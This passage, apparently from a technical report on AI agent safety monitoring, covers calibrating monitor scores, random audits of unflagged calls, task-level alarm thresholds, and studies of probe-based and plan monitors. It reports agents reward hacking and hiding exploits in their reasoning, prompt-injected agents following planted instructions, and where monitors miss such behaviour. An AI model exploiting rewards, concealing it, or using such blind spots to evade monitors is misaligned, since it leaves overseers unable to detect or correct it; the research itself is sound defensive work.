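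The example depends on what counts as failure. An agent that refuses to issue a refund has failed its task but hasn't taken an unsafe action, such as deleting data. A predictor of unsafe actions would be less likely to reverse direction than a predictor of failed tasks, provided the labels mean the same thing in both domains.

### The same activation in different contexts

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, found a similar problem inside a single environment. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. They fine-tuned versions of the model Qwen on harmless examples, on examples of reward hacking, or on mixtures of the two. The models then played a text game of household tasks with added loopholes, such as choosing an easy grader. A probe-like monitor scored each step from 0 to 1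 by how much the model's activations resembled those of a reward hacker:

| Version | Average activation score | Steps that exploited a loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Control (harmless examples only) | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Mix10 | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Mix50 | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Hack (reward hacking only) | 0.966 | 1.9% |

A developer who calibrated the monitor on the Hack version would map scores near 0.97 to about a 2% chance of an exploit. On Mix50, where the scores are slightly lower, that mapping would be wrong by a factor of more than 20. The error comes partly from the labels, which trained Wilhelm and Kao's monitor to distinguish the Hack version's activations from the Control version's. Its score therefore reflects how a model was trained rather than what it is about to do.

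They also tried to predict whether the next action would be bad in a broad sense, including invalid moves and steps backwards. The activation score alone improved the area under the precision-recall curve by only 0.020 over a random ranking. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next word and the context, such as the previous action and the available loopholes, raised the improvement to 0.164. For exploits alone, the improvement rose only from 0.109 with the activation score to 0.111 with everything included. The evidence for adding context is therefore strongest for the broad label, and it comes mainly from one family of models in one modified game.

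### Calibration within groups

A score can be calibrated on average but wrong for every kind of call. Suppose half the calls with a score of 2% are shell commands with a true risk of 1%, and half are emails with a true risk of 3%. If emails grow to 90% of these calls, their average risk rises to 2.8%, although neither kind of call has become more dangerous. Separate scores of 1% for shell commands and 3% for emails would have stayed correct under any mix.

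False-alarm rates also change with the mix of calls. A threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% on shell commands and 1.8% on emails meets a 1% budget when safe calls are evenly split between the two, but its overall rate rises to 1.64% when nine in ten are emails. Setting a separate threshold for each group fixes this and requires only safe calls. Fitting a separate calibration map for each group also requires unsafe examples from every group, so ten groups with 30 examples each would need 300. A compromise that needs fewer unsafe examples is to fit one slope for all groups and a separate intercept for each, pulling the intercepts of small groups towards the average.

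The groups should be defined by whatever changes the risk behind a given score, whether that is the tool, the customer, the type of task or the permissions. Permissions are easy to overlook. Xiao built 64 pairs of cases in which the task, the retrieved contact and the proposed reply were identical, but an outside policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A fixed answer based on the text alone was right in 64 of the 128 cases, while checking the policy gave the right answer in all 128. If an operator moves a monitor to a company with stricter rules, some of the same calls that were safe before become unsafe. A new map can correct the average risk, but the monitor needs the rules to distinguish allowed calls from forbidden ones.

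### When only alarms get labels

All of these repairs require recent labels, but reviewers normally label only the calls that raised an alarm. This leaves calls below the threshold unlabeled, and the obvious ways of filling that gap introduce bias.

One mistake is to count every call without an alarm as safe. In the running example, that hides 200 unsafe calls a month. The refitted map then estimates the risk just below the threshold as close to zero, when it is about 1%. A smooth map will also underestimate the risk just above the threshold, so some calls that deserved a review will no longer get one. The next refit will lack the labels those reviews would have produced, so the error grows.

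Fitting a new predictor on the old monitor's alarms has the opposite effect and overestimates risk. Say the new predictor gives the same score to 10,000 calls, of which the old monitor had flagged 1,000. Reviewers found 70 unsafe calls among those 1,000, and 30 more went unnoticed among the other 9,000. The true risk at that score is 1%, but the estimate from the labelled calls is 7%. This happens because the old monitor flagged riskier calls using information that the new score doesn't capture.

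### Auditing a random sample of the calls that pass

The remedy is to review a random sample of the calls that didn't trigger an alarm. OpenAI described such a system for its own agents in a post of 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, probes on the model's activations screen the agents' activity first, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if that means false alarms. An AI reviewer then checks everything the probes flag and a random 5% of what they pass. Frontier training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the AI reviewer. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), another account of the post, OpenAI reviews the 5% because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment.

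In the running example, 989,210 calls a month pass without an alarm, so a 5% audit covers about 49,460 of them. If the auditors find 10 unsafe calls, the estimate for all the calls that passed is 10 / 0.05, or 200. With so few cases, chance affects this estimate a lot. The 95% interval for the true average behind a count of 10 is 4.8 to 18.4, which corresponds to roughly 96 to 368 missed calls. With 800 unsafe calls among the alarms, the detection rate is between 68% and 89%.

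At $5 a call, human reviewers would charge about $247,000 a month for this audit, more than the $154,000 that the monitor's reviews and misses cost together. An automatic reviewer at $0.50 a call would cost about $25,000, but if it wrongly flags one safe call in a thousand, it will report about 49 safe calls along with the 10 unsafe ones, raising the estimate of missed calls from 200 to almost 1,200. Having people check those 59 cases costs under $300 and removes this error. Unsafe calls that the automatic reviewer overlooks are harder to correct for, because somebody must first measure what share of unsafe calls it catches. If that share is 80%, the operator can divide the estimate by 0.8.

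To use alarms and audited calls together, the developer weights each reviewed call by wᵢ = 1/qᵢ, where qᵢ is the probability that the call would be reviewed. An alarm has a weight of 1, and an audited call has a weight of 1/0.05, or 20. The estimated number of unsafe calls is then

Σ wᵢyᵢ = 800 × 1 + 10 × 20 = 1,000,

where yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe call and 0 for a safe one. Without the weights, 810 of the 60,250 reviewed calls would be unsafe, for an apparent base rate of 1.3% instead of 0.1%. The same weights go into the fit of the map, which minimises

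−Σ wᵢ × [yᵢ ln(pᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)].

An unweighted fit gives much the same curve with less noise if the score alone determined which calls were reviewed and the map has the right shape. The weights protect the fit if either condition fails.

Most of the reviews in a uniform 5% sample go to calls that are almost certainly safe. With the normally distributed scores, about 152 of the 200 missed unsafe calls are among the 57,000 calls that score just below the threshold. Auditing half of those 57,000 and 2% of the rest takes slightly fewer reviews than the uniform audit and finds about 77 unsafe calls instead of 10. The extra unsafe calls help greatly in fitting the map near the threshold, but they improve the estimate of the total number missed only a little, because each unsafe call found in the 2% sample has a weight of 50. The developer should keep the 2% sample, since a form of misbehaviour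 that the predictor has never learned to recognise could get the lowest scores.

### A recalibration routine

The operator should track four things, for the service as a whole and for each large group of calls:

- the distribution of scores, including the share above the threshold
- the number of confirmed unsafe calls among the alarms, compared with the sum of their predicted probabilities
- the false-alarm rate, from recent calls that reviewers found to be safe
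- the weighted number of unsafe calls found by the random audit

The score distribution needs no labels and can be checked every day, but it can show only that something has changed, not what. The number of confirmed alarms reveals a change quickly, because when 800 are expected in a month, a departure of more than about 7% is unlikely to be chance. The audit takes much longer to reveal a change because it finds few unsafe calls. When 10 are expected in a month, 17 or more would occur by chance about once in 37 months.

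Small calibration errors aren't worth correcting, because expected loss changes slowly near the best threshold. A sensible rule is to refit when the estimated risk near the threshold is off by more than a factor of two and the error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| What the labels show | What to refit |
|---|---|
| The odds are off by about the same factor at low and high scores | The intercept |
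| The odds are off by different factors in different groups | One intercept per group |
| The error grows or shrinks with the score | The whole map |
| The false-alarm rate exceeds the budget | The threshold, on recent safe calls |
| Risk no longer rises with the score | The predictor |

Suppose the base rate has doubled to 0.2%. The number of alarms rises by only 7%, from 10,790 to 11,580, but the confirmed unsafe calls among them double from 800 to 1,600. If the calibration slope is still close to 1, the developer can correct for this by adding ln 2, or about 0.7, to every score's log-odds. A call that used to get 0.5% now gets 1% and goes to a reviewer. About ten unsafe calls are enough to estimate this shift, while refitting the slope as well takes 30 or more.

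The developer should refit the map on part of the new labels and use the rest to check that the new map beats the old one, rather than first spending labels to test whether the old map still works. Afrin and Shihab tried a statistical test that almost never rejects a good map. Even with 1,024 labels from each task, it detected only 13% of the bad maps, whereas 16 labels were enough to fit a useful temperature. For a monitor, the 16 would have to include several unsafe calls, but refitting should still come first.

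Updates need more than this routine. To fit a map for a new predictor or rating prompt, the developer can run it on stored calls that already have labels. This requires no new reviews if the stored labels include their audit weights. An update to the agent's model is harder to handle, because the stored calls show what the old agent did. If the monitor is a probe on the agent's activations, the update changes both the score and the behaviour, as it did between the versions of Qwen that Wilhelm and Kao compared. The developer can fit a provisional map by replaying old transcripts through the new model, but then has to check it on the new agent's own calls.

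The first 10,000 calls after an update take about seven hours in the running example and produce around 108 alarms, enough to reveal a large error in the high scores. Calls the monitor misses take weeks to show up, so it makes sense to audit a larger share during the first month. The larger audit matters most if the update included training that punished the agent for setting off the monitor. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has seen agents keep exploiting their rewards while hiding it in their reasoning, and it leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training sample so that models have no incentive to hide. An agent that had learned to avoid the monitor would set off fewer alarms without changing the false-alarm rate, and probably only the random audit would catch the change.

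## When one task contains many scored actions

An agent may make 50 calls while working on one request, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per call can produce false alarms on far more than 1% of requests. Builders of monitors therefore also disagree about the alarm unit, which is whether the operator counts and handles alarms per action, per task or per session.

Suppose the running example's million monthly calls come from 20,000 tasks of 50 calls each. If every alarm sends one call to a reviewer for $5, the 9,990 false alarms cost $49,950 no matter how they are spread across tasks, so the operator should count alarms by call. If an alarm halts the task until its user comes back, a second alarm in the same task adds little disruption, so the operator should count alarms by task. Snowflake's reviewers read entire sessions, so their unit is the session.

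### How false alarms add up

If a task contains n safe calls, each with a false-alarm rate of p, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Safe calls in the task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% per call | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 92.3% |
| 1% per call | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% |

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that the rate per call doesn't determine the rate per task, because alarms within a task may depend on one another. Whatever the dependence, the task's rate R satisfies

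p ≤ R ≤ min(1, np).

R ranges from p, if the calls in a task always trigger alarms together, to np, if no task ever has more than one alarm. For 50 calls at 1%, that is 1% to 50%. In the running example, the 9,990 false alarms could disturb between 200 and 9,990 tasks, and would disturb about 7,900 if they were independent. The real number is probably below 7,900 because similar calls tend to get similar scores, but the operator has to count alarms by task to know it.

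An operator who wants false alarms in at most 1% of tasks could rely on the upper bound and allow a false alarm rate of 0.01/50, or 0.02%, per call. With the normally distributed scores from the earlier example, this would cut the detection rate from 80% to 36%. If false alarms cluster within tasks, this limit is stricter than the 1% target requires, and the monitor misses unsafe calls it could have caught.

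Detection rates also depend on whether they are measured per call or per task. If a monitor flags 80% of unsafe calls and 1% of safe ones, a task with one unsafe call and 49 safe ones triggers at least one alarm with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 88%. The extra eight points come from tasks where the monitor misses the unsafe call but flags a safe one. These false alarms help only if the reviewer reads the whole task rather than just the flagged call.

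### What action probabilities give for a whole task

Adding up the calibrated probabilities for single calls gives the expected number of unsafe calls, even when the calls depend on one another. But dependence affects how far the actual number tends to be from the expected one. If 800 alarms a month are expected to be for unsafe calls and these calls occur independently, the actual number will usually be within 7% of 800. If they come in bursts of ten, it will usually be within about 22%, so an operator who checks calibration by comparing the actual and expected numbers needs to see a larger gap before suspecting a problem.

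The sum is also not the probability that a task goes wrong. If every task has 50 calls, each with a calibrated risk of 1%, the sum is 0.5 per task. This could mean that half the tasks contain one unsafe call, or that one task in 100 contains 50.

Multiplying the step probabilities gives the exact chance that all steps succeed only when each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* gives an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, so multiplication puts the chance of both succeeding at 1/4. If one coin toss makes both steps succeed or fail together, the true chance is 1/2. If heads makes only the first step succeed and tails only the second, the true chance is zero. The step probabilities are perfectly calibrated in both cases.

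The paper also measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. For both models tested, a step was more likely to succeed after a run of successes, and beyond the first few steps, multiplying the average success rates underestimated the chance that every step had succeeded. If safe calls cluster in the same way, multiplying their probabilities will overstate a task's risk.

The highest score in a task can understate the task's risk. If 50 calls each score 1%, the highest score is 1%, but up to half of such tasks could go wrong. The highest score can also overstate the risk of the call that received it, because choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one with a large upward error. Suppose all 50 calls have a true risk of 1%, and the predictor's log-odds contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the 50 errors averages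 about 2.25, which multiplies the odds by 9.5, so the top call would typically score about 8.7%.

A calibration map fitted only on calls like these would remove the error by turning every score into 1%. A map fitted on the whole service might assign 8.7% correctly to most calls with that raw score, but that estimate could still be far too high for the top call in a long, routine task. The developer can check for this by comparing predicted and observed risk among only the highest-scoring calls of each task.

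### Calibrating on whole tasks

One remedy is to fit the calibration map on summaries of finished tasks. In the simplest version, the developer takes each task's highest score, labels the task unsafe if any of its calls was unsafe, and fits Platt scaling to these scores and labels. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) uses 48 summaries of the probabilities that a model gave to its words during a run, such as how they changed between steps and how much they varied within a step. A logistic regression turns the summaries into a probability that the agent's answer is correct.

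On HLE, a set of very hard questions, the ECE was 0.031, compared with 0.436 for a temperature-scaled score based on the last step alone. The AUROC rose only from 0.628 to 0.644, so the main improvement was in the overall level of the probabilities, which temperature scaling can't shift. On the science questions of GPQA, the AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.706, which suggests the earlier steps contained useful information. But the method predicts correct answers rather than safe behaviour, and a score based on a finished run comes too late to stop an action. The NEXUS monitor of Hossain and colleagues avoids this delay by scoring a whole plan in advance, as long as the agent follows the plan.

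*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) combines the step scores s into 1 − Π(1 − s), which always lies between the highest step score and the sum. It uses complete labelled runs to choose the cut-off, so the combined score needn't be a probability and the steps can depend on one another in any way. The rule limits the share of all runs that both pass the check and turn out to be failures. It doesn't limit false alarms, and the failure rate among the runs that pass can be much higher than the limit. With a limit of 5%, half the passing runs could be failures if only a tenth of runs pass. The formula also tends to give longer tasks higher scores. Five calls scored 5% each combine to 23%, and fifty combine to 92%.

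### Scoring the task so far

A monitor that has to act during the task can instead learn from prefixes, meaning the steps up to a given point. Lin et al. and Huang et al. train monitors this way. If the score is the probability that the whole task will go wrong, the operator doesn't have to combine the scores of separate calls.

Such a score would also limit how many tasks trigger an alarm, however long the tasks are. Suppose 5% of tasks go wrong and the monitor raises an alarm when the probability first reaches 25%. If the probability is right given everything that has happened so far, at least a quarter of the tasks with an alarm will go wrong. Since only 5% of all tasks go wrong, at most 20% can trigger an alarm.

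When one task contains many scored actions, ordinary calibration is not enough, because it only makes the score right on average over all cases with the same score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends checking calibration separately at each point in a run, since scores that are too low early on can offset scores that are too high later. In its tests on runs of up to 50 steps, pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late. Only longer tasks reach the late steps, so the groups used to check calibration there are smaller and may be unrepresentative.

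The training label also affects when alarms come. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor for robots with labels that rose steadily from 0 to 1 during each failed run. Its first alarm came 45% of the way through a failed run on average, counting missed failures as 100%. When every moment of a failed run was labelled 1 instead, the first alarm came later, at 95% on average. In PrefixGuard, by contrast, labelling every step of a failed run as positive produced earlier alarms than labelling only the last four. The rising labels in ReAP are not probabilities, so an operator still has to use data to calibrate the score or set a threshold.

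### Setting the threshold on each task's maximum

Under the second view, the developer can record the highest score in each safe task and apply the usual counting rule to those maxima, as Schirmer and colleagues did for whole solutions. The required sample sizes stay the same but are now numbers of safe tasks, so a 1% limit with 95% confidence requires 299 safe tasks. Dependence within a task doesn't matter, because each task contributes one number.

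The threshold can also vary over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, fits a band to the scores of complete successful runs. If new runs resemble the old ones, the share of successful runs that ever leave the band stays within the chosen limit. The ReAP experiments compared such a band with thresholds set separately for each moment. The separate thresholds raised their first alarm earlier in failed runs, on average 15% of the way through against 45% for the band, but they also raised more false alarms. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs without an alarm, was 0.62 for the separate thresholds and 0.74 for the band. But when Liu and colleagues divided each run into ten coarse stages, the band became so conservative that it raised hardly any timely alarms.

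A monitor with several parts needs one limit on false alarms for the whole monitor. ReAP raises an alarm if either of its two scores crosses its own threshold, so limiting each score's false alarm rate to 15% guarantees only a combined rate of at most 30%. In one test with 75 successful runs, the two parts raised false alarms on 13 and 14 runs, and at least one of them did so on 21 runs, or 28%. The developer could control the combined rate directly by putting both scores on a common scale and calibrating the larger of the two.

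Coarse scores can also prevent a monitor from ever raising an alarm. Huang and colleagues tested a simplified PrefixGuard that sorts runs into a limited number of risk states. With a 10% limit, 25 of 48 trained monitors never raised an alarm, because too many successful runs reached the highest state and the threshold had to exclude it.

Longer tasks are also more likely to trigger a false alarm at the same threshold. If 1% of 50-call tasks trigger one and the calls are independent, 3.9% of 200-call tasks will. Operators therefore have to recalibrate when tasks get longer, even if the individual calls look the same. Calibration tasks should also run to the end, because stopping a task at its first alarm hides any higher scores that would have come later.

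### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao tested whether monitors that read a model's activations can support an alarm, comparing them with monitors that read only visible text and with combinations of the two. Gao chose each threshold on calibration cases and then kept it fixed, aiming for at most 5% or 10% false alarms with 95% confidence.

The first setting uses the high-stakes prompts of McKenzie and colleagues. In the second, LASR, the monitor predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. In both, a case is one request. The third is AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls, and the monitor predicts whether the agent will carry them out. The agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, attempted each case up to ten times. A case counts as a false alarm if the monitor raises an alarm on any safe attempt, and as a detection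 if it raises one on any unsafe attempt. In the fourth setting, ST-WebAgentBench, an agent works in customer-management software and the monitor predicts whether the agent will fail its task.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | Detection at the 5% limit | False alarms at the 10% limit | Detection at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts, combined | 0.957 | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| LASR, combined | 0.935 | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
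| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 0.803 | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, activations averaged over the request | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Adding activations to the text clearly helped in the first two settings. At the 5% limit, detection rose from 38% to 64% on high-stakes prompts and from 61% to 72% on LASR, but neither result reached Gao's 80% target.

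On AgentDojo, the monitor with the best AUROC (0.922) was the least useful. This AUROC measures how well the monitor ranked individual attempts, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Allowing for chance, its detection rate there is probably below 10%. It also raised no false alarms at either limit, so a lower threshold might have worked better, but nothing in the calibration cases indicated this.

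The other three AgentDojo monitors exceeded the 10% limit, with false alarms on 14 or 15 of the 75 cases that had a safe attempt. Each monitor's threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration maxima, which should lead to about four false alarms. For the monitor with 14 false alarms, Gao puts the chance of that many at 0.17% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets contained different user tasks, which may explain the mismatch.

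Retries also affected the result. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each case and recalibrated, false-alarm rates at the 10% limit were 8.8% for the text monitor and 11.8% for the combined monitor. But across the ten possible choices of attempt, the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 94%.

The ST-WebAgentBench calibration set had only 23 independent safe cases, but a threshold needs 29 for the 10% limit and 59 for the 5% limit. The test set contained 2,237 scored steps, but more steps from the same tasks can't replace independent tasks. Without a valid threshold, the monitor raised no alarms, so its false-alarm rate of zero is meaningless.

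The AgentDojo evidence covers only one small agent and one type of attack. Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases in advance and labels the sample insufficient because it has only 38. The ten attempts are retries of one case rather than successive actions in a task, so the audit doesn't measure how false alarms build up over 50 different calls. Results from four chosen settings also don't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

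### What each view must concede

Even on the first view, a calibrated probability for each call is not enough when an alarm halts a whole task. The operator then needs the probability that the task goes wrong, and fitting that probability requires examples of unsafe tasks rather than unsafe calls. If the 1,000 unsafe calls in the running example occur ten to a task, only 100 of the 20,000 tasks are unsafe. Finding 30 of them by random review would mean reading 6,000 tasks, or 300,000 calls, which costs $1.5 million at $5 per call. Calibration would not have fixed the AgentDojo monitors either, because a calibration map fitted on the same cases would have kept the ranking and been exposed to the same mismatch.

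The main point against the second view is that its data cost more than they first seemed to. Checking every call in 299 safe tasks costs about $75,000, compared with $1,500 for 299 safe calls. The shortcut of treating unlabelled cases as safe also works badly for tasks. If each unsafe call falls in a different task, 5% of tasks are unsafe, and a threshold that flags at most 1% of all tasks can catch no more than a fifth of the unsafe ones.

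Reviewing tasks from the highest score downwards avoids most of this cost, because the threshold depends only on the highest few maximum scores from safe tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the normally distributed scores and a 1% limit, the developer would need to read fewer than 30 tasks, which would cost up to $7,500. A task-level threshold is therefore affordable, but the limit holds only for tasks like those in the calibration set. The AgentDojo monitors reached almost twice their limit when the tasks changed.

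## Whether calibration changes what the monitor and its reviewers do

A better-calibrated score is worth having only if the monitor or a reviewer treats some call differently because of it. A lower ECE doesn't show that this happens. Most experiments compare monitors with and without a score, or compare one threshold with another, so they provide little evidence about the effect of calibration.

### NEXUS: choosing between blocking and asking

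NEXUS, the plan monitor by Hossain and colleagues, uses its calibrated score for one specific choice. Nine fixed rules and a check of the tools' arguments first look for violations in the agent's plan. NEXUS then responds as follows:

- If there are two or more critical violations, it blocks the plan.
- If there is exactly one, it blocks the plan when the risk score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm.
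- If the worst violation is of high severity, it asks the user, and if it is of medium severity, it sends the plan back for revision.
- If there is no violation, it asks the user when the score is at least 0.70 and otherwise lets the plan run.

Hossain and colleagues trained the logistic regression behind the score on 240 plans and fitted the calibration map on another 60. On the 128 test plans, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score from 0.051 to 0.041 and the ECE to 0.013. Isotonic regression did slightly better, with a Brier score of 0.038 and an ECE of 0.012, although Hossain and colleagues write that Platt scaling had the lowest ECE. An ECE difference of 0.001 is not meaningful with 128 plans. Platt scaling is still the safer choice, because the 60 calibration plans probably included only about 12 safe ones.

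Adding the score to the rules raised the share of plans that got the right one of the four responses from 36.7% to 64.1%. The whole gain comes from 35 plans whose response changed from "ask" to "block", which was the correct label for all 35. The score hardly affected detection, because the rules had already flagged the unsafe plans that NEXUS caught. It caught 97 of the 103 unsafe plans at the chosen thresholds, and other thresholds barely changed that number.

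These results support having a score, but not necessarily calibrating it. Hossain and colleagues compared NEXUS with and without the score, but don't report whether raw and calibrated scores led to different decisions. Platt scaling keeps plans in the same order, so some threshold on the raw score would have moved the same 35 plans. Calibration could have changed decisions only if the threshold had been 0.75 for the raw score too, and then only for plans whose scores it moved across 0.75.

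The paper's cost function doesn't justify the threshold either. It assigns a cost of 0.3 to asking and 1 to blocking, and adds penalties for letting an unsafe plan run and for interfering with a safe one. Asking and blocking both avoid the first penalty, and both incur the second when the plan is safe, so the cost of asking is always 0.7 lower. The 35 correct moves from asking to blocking therefore made NEXUS worse by this measure.

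The function leaves out the chance that a user approves an unsafe plan. Let b be the cost of blocking a safe plan, r the cost of asking, L the loss from an unsafe plan and m the share of unsafe plans that users approve. Blocking is then cheaper when

p > (b − r) / (b + mL).

With b = $20, r = $5 and L = $500, the threshold is 75% if users never approve an unsafe plan. It falls to 3.3% if they approve 86.4% of unsafe plans, the rate at which testers approved a dangerous command in a study Anthropic commissioned. An error in m, the share of unsafe plans that users approve, can therefore move the correct threshold much further than Platt scaling moved most of the scores.

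The test set also limits where the score can be used, because 80% of its 128 plans are unsafe. A plan that scores 0.75 is therefore slightly less risky than the average plan in the set. In a service where 0.1% of plans are unsafe, the corrected risk for the same score is about 0.07%. An operator who copied both the score and the threshold to an ordinary service could block plans that are no riskier than the rest, apart from any risk indicated by the rule violation itself.

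NEXUS also did worse on 200 plans written without reference to its rules. Of the 71 it should have blocked, it blocked 30, asked the user about 35 and let 6 run.

### STARS: better retrieval with worse calibration

*STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's attempts to use "skills", tools that a user can install. One score describes what the skill can do, and another describes the particular request and its context. The paper's "calibrated fusion" stretches each score so that its usual range fills 0 to 1, then takes a weighted average. The default settings stretch a context score of 0.32 to 1.

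This procedure isn't calibration in the usual sense, because nothing in it ties the result to a frequency of harm. The targets combine a recommended action (0 for allow, 0.5 for escalate, 1 for block) with a hand-designed estimate of risk, so the ECE measures agreement with a constructed number rather than with observed harm.

On 450 familiar test calls, fusion raised the ECE from 0.216 with the context score alone to 0.277. But a reviewer who examined the top 10% of calls would have found nine of the 76 high-risk ones instead of eight, compared with between seven and eight for random picks. On 450 calls with an unfamiliar type of prompt injection, fusion raised the ECE from 0.289 to 0.298 and the number found from 24 to 25 of 164, compared with about 16 for random picks. The ranking improved more clearly there in AUPRC, which rose from 0.405 to 0.439.

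An operator could avoid this trade-off by fitting a strictly increasing map to the fused score. This could improve the score's calibration without changing the ranking, so the extra case would still be in the top 10%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two policies that rank calls equally well but use different weights and thresholds. These counts for the familiar test calls follow from the published rates:

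| | Thresholds 0.60 and 0.75 | Thresholds 0.30 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.081 | 0.152 |
| Caught, of 202 calls to escalate or block | 5 | 48 |
| Tasks interrupted, of 248 safe calls | 20 | 68 |

The policy with the lower ECE interrupts far fewer tasks, but mainly because its thresholds are about twice as high. Which policy is cheaper depends on the costs and the base rate. In the test set, the policy with the higher ECE catches 43 more unsafe calls and interrupts 48 more safe ones, so it is cheaper if a missed call costs at least 12% more than an interruption. In the running example, where one call in a thousand is unsafe, it would catch about 213 more unsafe calls a month, worth $106,000, but interrupt about 193,000 more safe ones, costing $967,000 at $5 each. Choosing the policy with the lower ECE would be wrong in the first case and right in the second, because ECE doesn't account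 for the costs or the base rate in use.

### An accurate probability still needs a decision rule

A good decision needs both an accurate probability and a suitable threshold, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, study the two separately. In their model, an agent makes a prediction, estimates the probability p that it is right, and either acts or passes the case to a person. A person's time costs c_ℓ and a wrong action costs c_w. Their first theorem restates the cost-based threshold of the first view as a probability of being right. The agent should escalate when p is below

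τ* = 1 − c_ℓ / c_w.

In the running example, that is 99%.

The second theorem covers an agent whose estimates are all off by the same amount μ. The agent acts whenever its true chance of being right is at least τ* − μ, and its expected cost grows with the size of μ, whether it is overconfident or underconfident. In the running example, an agent that is one point overconfident will act when it has a 98% chance of being right. The expected loss is then $10, while a review would have cost $5. An agent that is one point underconfident escalates unless its true chance of being right is 100%.

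DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models four tasks based on recorded human decisions, such as predicting whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In the main runs, the prompt included the accuracy of a simple decision tree on similar cases, which let the researchers estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

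That accuracy ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, meaning that their fitted lines never fell to 50%. By the formula, GPT-5-mini acted as if an error were about twice as bad as a review, and GPT-5-nano, at 91%, acted as if it were 11 times as bad.

The researchers then left out the accuracy figure and used each model's escalation rate to infer its implicit estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition combinations. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions its inferred accuracy ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Confidence was also a poor predictor of caution. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were 97% accurate, yet it had one of the highest thresholds for acting.

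Two models then faced a case in which an error cost four times as much as a review, which puts the right threshold at 75%. The table gives the share of correct choices between acting and escalating:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

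Even with the accuracy and the cost ratio both in the prompt, Qwen chose wrongly 36% of the time. It needed extended reasoning to use the two numbers well. The same problem could affect any design that lets a language model decide how to act on a calibrated score, but not one in which ordinary code compares the score with a threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen to write out the expected-cost calculation, after which it chose correctly almost every time, even on a task left out of training. When they removed the accuracy figure, the model generated a made-up one, usually between 75% and 85%, and still did the arithmetic correctly. Its share of correct choices fell to about 84% overall and to between 48% and 68% at a cost ratio of four. At extreme cost ratios, the made-up figures rarely changed the decision.

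That result is good evidence that a wrong probability can make decisions worse, because the rule stayed the same and only the number changed. But the experiment compared a true probability with an invented one, whereas an operator has to choose between a raw score and a calibrated one. The researchers also counted correct choices without measuring how much harm the wrong ones would do, and no real system was at risk.

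### Reviewers who tire

So far, we have assumed that each alarm costs a fixed $5 and that the quality of a review doesn't depend on how many came before it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops the second assumption. It uses 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan, the only labeller, marked 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Rules scored the clear cases from 0 to 100, and a language model scored the others.

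To test how debatable such labels are, Turan had a language model label the actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, leaving 30% that weren't, while the cautious reviewer called 45 safe, leaving 64%. A score calibrated to either of these reviewers would be off by about a factor of two for the other. All three were prompts to a model, though, and people might agree more or less.

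In Turan's simulation, a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, reliability drops by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ is the number of reviews so far. If the monitor escalates too little, dangerous actions pass without a review. If it escalates too much, a tired reviewer approves them. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating everything let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the best rate was 72%, and the corresponding figures were 22% and 39%.

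The same effect can be worked out for the running example. Assume that reviewers catch every unsafe call as long as they get no more than 5,000 alarms a month. Each further 500 alarms lowers the share they catch by one percentage point, down to a minimum of 20%. The scores are normally distributed, as before:

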